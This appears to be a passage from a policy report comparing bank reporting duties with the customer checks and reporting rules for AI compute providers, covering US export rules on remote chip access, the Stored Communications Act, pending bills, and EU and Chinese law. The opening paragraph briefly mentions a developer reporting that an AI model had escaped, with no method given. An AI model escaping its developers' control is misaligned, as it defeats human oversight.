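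Duties on activity also have a gap, because they depend on developers that the government knows about and that are mostly truthful. OpenAI published a long account of its failure, but a group that wanted a model for an attack would not submit it for testing or report that it had escaped. Even an honest company such as Orrin Labs might not realise it had become large enough for the rules to apply.

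Identity records are most useful here. If providers tell the government which customers use more than a certain amount of compute, officials can compare that list with the developers that have filed test results. If Orrin is on the first list but not the second, an official can call and ask why, without deciding whether Orrin looks like a criminal.

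## What law stands behind the duty, at home and abroad

As of early December 2026, no federal law in force required American compute providers to give the government such a list. Passing such a law would only be a start, since American banks had a legal duty to report for about fifteen years before most of them took it seriously.

### Why banks began to comply

The Treasury left most compliance checks under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to bank regulators, whose main concern was whether banks were solvent. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston, the Bank of Boston's main subsidiary, pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks, most of them Swiss. It had also wrongly exempted from reporting two property companies controlled by the Angiulos, a local organised-crime family.

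The $500,000 fine was about 0.04% of the unreported cash, too small to frighten anyone. But other banks now knew that prosecutors would bring such a case, and that newspapers would print a respectable bank's name next to a crime family's. Dozens of banks searched their records and admitted similar failures, and the number of reports rose sharply, as Egan and Heim note. In 1987 regulators began requiring every bank to have a compliance programme.

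### What compute providers have instead

Banks now have much stronger reasons to comply than they did in 1985. Compute providers share few of them.

| | American banks | American compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A charter and deposit insurance, which regulators can withdraw | None needed to rent out chips in the United States |
| Inspection | A full examination every 12 to 18 months | No routine examination of customer checks |
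| Penalties | Fines, prosecution and limits on growth | Fines, prosecution and loss of export privileges, but only for breaking export or sanctions law |
| Reporting a suspicion | Compulsory, and the customer can't win damages for it | Voluntary, and restricted by the Stored Communications Act |

Losing its charter is a serious threat to a bank, which can't take deposits without one. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, its regulator must consider revoking the charter, but regulators are reluctant to do that to a large bank. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, it stayed open but paid about $3 billion, some 6,000 times the Bank of Boston's fine, not adjusted for inflation. Its regulator also stopped its American banks from growing by capping their assets. Hospitals, airlines and banks run their systems on hyperscalers' machines, so a government would find it at least as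 hard to close a hyperscaler as a large bank, and a cap on growth would be a more believable threat.

Examiners read the files behind a bank's decisions and can ask why an officer dismissed an alarm about Marlow's cash deposits, so the bank can't assume that a poor check will stay hidden. Cloud companies have some experience of being examined, because the Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine the services these companies provide to banks. But those examiners check whether the bank's data is safe, and have no reason to ask who else is renting the chips.

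The Commerce Department came closer to bank-style supervision in 2024, when it let foreign data centres apply for "validated end-user" status. An approved operator could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, and in return accepted inspections and reporting duties. It could lose this status, somewhat as a bank can lose its charter. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the export rule of November 2026 abolished the status for data centres.

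Export penalties can be large. In 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. But if Orrin Labs is American-owned and on no government list, its provider can skip every customer check without breaking an export rule.

### When a provider may not report

A provider that volunteers information about a customer to the government may break the law. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers any firm that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network, a description that fits renting out AI chips well. Such a firm may not knowingly give a customer's records, including their name, payments and usage logs, to a government body unless an exception applies. The act protects the contents of files more strictly.

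Suppose an engineer at Orrin's provider finds signs that Orrin is secretly training a model for a company on the Entity List. The provider may tell another business, because the ban on sharing records applies only to sharing with governments. It may tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in urgent danger of death or serious injury, or if it has to do so to protect its own rights or property. A suspected export violation doesn't clearly fit either exception, and if the provider misjudges, Orrin can sue. The provider may also report with Orrin's consent, which a careful provider could ask for in the contract.

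The government can still demand the records. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as name, address and means of payment. For fuller logs, officials need a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. Like the searches by name that banks carry out, both work when officials already have a suspect, but they don't help when the provider is the first to suspect something.

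Marlow's bank, by contrast, must report a suspicion, and since 1992 the law has protected banks from customers who sue over such reports. CDT, the civil-liberties group, cited the Stored Communications Act in objecting to the 2024 draft rule, because a department can't override an act of Congress by regulation. A compulsory scheme would therefore be safest if Congress wrote the exception into law.

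The restriction matters least when a company supplies its own compute. Google, for example, has no outside customer to protect when it reports on DeepMind's use of its chips.

### Screening as a condition of buying chips

The first customer-check requirement of 2026 came with a relaxation of export controls. Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to ship Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review for chips rated below 21,000 units of total processing performance, a limit that excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

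An American exporter that wants such a licence must certify that the Chinese recipient will use know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Its application must describe the checks and list any remote users located in, or belonging to a company from, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The recipient must also limit the computing services it sells to others. The bureau says officials will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for officials to look at each one closely.

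If a German bank keeps a dollar account at an American bank, the American bank has to assess how well the German bank checks its own customers. This arrangement, called *correspondent banking*, lets an American bank's duties reach a foreign one. But the American bank handles every payment through that account and can close it, whereas Nvidia doesn't ordinarily see who is renting an H200 chip after delivering it.

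The United States would also be relying on gatekeepers it distrusts to turn away companies it distrusts more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba both run large clouds and are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

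The rule has been in force since 15 January 2026, but hardly anyone has had to follow it. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) put H200 sales in China at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, and Nvidia has since halted the shipments.

### Whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it

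According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export rules. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The bureau could stop Nvidia from selling a chip to a company in Shanghai, but on this view it could not stop the company from renting the same chip in Jakarta.

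The Remote Access Security Act would change this by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted technology much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. It had not cleared the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress takes over in January 2027.

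The closest banking precedent for the Remote Access Security Act is the 1992 act that let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions. In both, Congress gives a department the power to impose a duty and leaves the details to regulation. But the 1992 act covered any customer, American or foreign. The Remote Access Security Act is about foreign access to controlled technology, so it would not help an official find out what Orrin was training if Orrin were American-owned.

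In November the bureau went ahead without the act. It had to regulate rental through its existing power over chips, so the new rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that rent too much computing power to companies from China or another restricted country. If a data centre takes on such customers after delivery, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, although they have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner or operator must then obtain permission, even for chips it installed before the change, and even if it had no part in importing them.

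WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law allows all of this. The bureau had campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency press release. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual lawsuits against regulations, so a court may not rule on the question until the department tries to punish someone.

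The bureau also claims that much of this was already illegal. In October 2023 it had restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The bureau reads that rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company is the only remote user or takes more than half of the computing power. Companies that sold chips to such data centres are supposed to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rental, and mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about past deals "contestable", but they have had an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

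One exception would be hard to police. A data centre needs no licence under this control if it provides the capacity only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and posts, and if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. But a company could tell the operator that it was using 5,000 chips to recommend videos when it was using some of them to train a language model. Workload classification might expose that lie, but it would help less if the company were running a chatbot.

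The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, so its terms may still change. Because it works through exports and transfers abroad, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre in Virginia.

### Voluntary reports and paid informants

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026 to address rentals from US-based clouds. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. Companies have good reason to want that clarity because of the Stored Communications Act.

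A voluntary report from a compute provider would resemble a bank's suspicious activity report, except that the provider would not have to file it. Removing the legal risk of reporting helps a provider that already wants to report, but one that fears losing a large customer could still legally stay silent. A voluntary system would at least produce fewer of the defensive reports that banks file mainly to protect themselves from their examiners.

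The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people to report export violations. It would give informants 10 to 30% of the fine if their information led to one, and would protect them from retaliation at work. For a $300 million penalty like Seagate's, the informant would receive $30 million to $90 million. The Treasury has a similar programme for money laundering, with the same percentage range.

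Informants may be more useful for compute than for banking, because an engineer at Orrin knows what a job is for and the provider doesn't. An informant can also report a customer the provider doesn't want to lose. But the reward comes out of a fine, so if the violator is a shell company in Kuala Lumpur with nothing in its bank account, the informant takes a serious risk and gets nothing. The act would also pay only for information about export violations, so it would offer nothing to an engineer who thought a lawful American project was dangerous.

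Neither bill had become law by early December. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add chip controls to the annual defence act, which Congress nearly always passes, but they don't list the Cloud Security Act or the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act among the bills whose text lawmakers were circulating. They do list the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

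### Dollars and chips

American banking law reaches foreign banks because they need dollars. A bank in Riga that wants to make dollar payments for its customers normally needs an account at an American bank, and the Treasury can order American banks to close it. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed such an order against ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks, which it accused of large-scale money laundering. Customers withdrew their money, other banks stopped dealing with ABLV, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail, although the order was still only a proposal.

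Foreign banks face similar rules at home. About 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force. Its assessors review each country's laws and how well they work, and it publishes a list of countries that fall short. Banks elsewhere then check payments from those countries more closely, which gives governments a reason to get off the list, but many still apply the standards badly.

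Compute has no such standard. The United States relies instead on most data centres wanting chips designed by American companies. It claims control over those chips wherever they are, including when a foreign company builds them into its own servers. It also threatens governments directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, says that a country that tolerates evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export system. This threat resembles the task force's list, but one government decides which countries face it, and the others have no say in the standard.

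A bank needs dollars every day, whereas a data centre needs Nvidia's permission mainly when it buys chips. For example, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers for about $100 million, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai company working in finance and health care, would use them. The racks held about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which INF Tech could not lawfully have bought for itself in China. As companies generally understood the bureau's position at the time, the rental was legal.

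An identity check would not have stopped the deal, because Indosat knew who its customer was and had no duty to turn it away. Egan and Heim's threshold would have been slow to catch it. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, which is 40% of its peak, the cluster needs about 500 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The November rule is much stricter because it depends on the chips' speed and the customer's nationality. At Nvidia's published speeds, the cluster's 2,300 chips total roughly seven times the limit for restricted companies.

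If Indosat is still renting that capacity to INF Tech, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. If it carries on without one, it risks "future export restrictions" under the rule. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips. A company content with its current chips could ignore the threat for several years, until they wear out or become too slow to be worth running, whereas ABLV could not have ignored the threat it faced for even several weeks.

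Restrictions can come late, as they did for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. Commerce agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. The Commerce Department, which says it followed proper procedure, added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing cuts off legal supplies of new American chips but doesn't switch off the ones Megaspeed already has.

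Congress may try to extend control over chips beyond delivery. A bill by Senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to be able to report their location, and exporters to notify the government if a chip turned up somewhere it should not be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill in March by 42 votes to none, Roll Call reported. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI objected that it would make foreign buyers distrust American products. Location reports would help against smuggling, but they would not have revealed anything about INF Tech, because its chips were in Jakarta, where the paperwork said they were.

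In the meantime, much of the checking falls to Nvidia, which has started to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress doubt that it can do this well. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel in December, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the company had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he had not seen clearly enough "until recently" where the company stood in geopolitics, and that it was strengthening its safeguards. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it loses a sale whenever it refuses a customer.

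The hearings resemble those that followed the Bank of Boston case in 1985. That scandal, at one well-known bank, led others to examine their own records, and Congress passed a stronger law the next year. Nvidia's troubles have already produced new compliance measures at the company and more support for legislation. But in 1986 Congress was adding to a reporting duty that every bank already had. Compute providers have no such duty in 2026, and most of the bills before Congress concern China.

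### Duties in Europe and China

The European Union does not appear to have a comparable duty. Its AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 FLOP. A compute provider doesn't have to confirm the figure or say who its customers are, though cloud companies have separate duties to secure their systems and report serious cyber incidents. European law does require bank-style identity checks elsewhere. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, proof of identity and payment details before letting it sell. A trader on such a marketplace may therefore face a stricter identity check than a company renting 10,000 AI chips in Europe.

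China is closer to the banking model in some respects. A company generally needs a telecommunications licence to run a commercial cloud there, and it could lose that licence. Customers of the large clouds have to register under their real names. But these identity rules are meant to let the state trace what people do online. They have no compute threshold and don't single out customers that are training powerful models. China regulates public chatbots mainly through the companies that offer them, which must register with the authorities.

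Chinese law could even work against the American checks. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue. Suppose Alibaba received H200s under the January rule and a Chinese company on the American Entity List asked to rent some. If Alibaba agreed, its supplier could lose the export licence, but if Alibaba refused because of the list, the company could sue it in a Chinese court.
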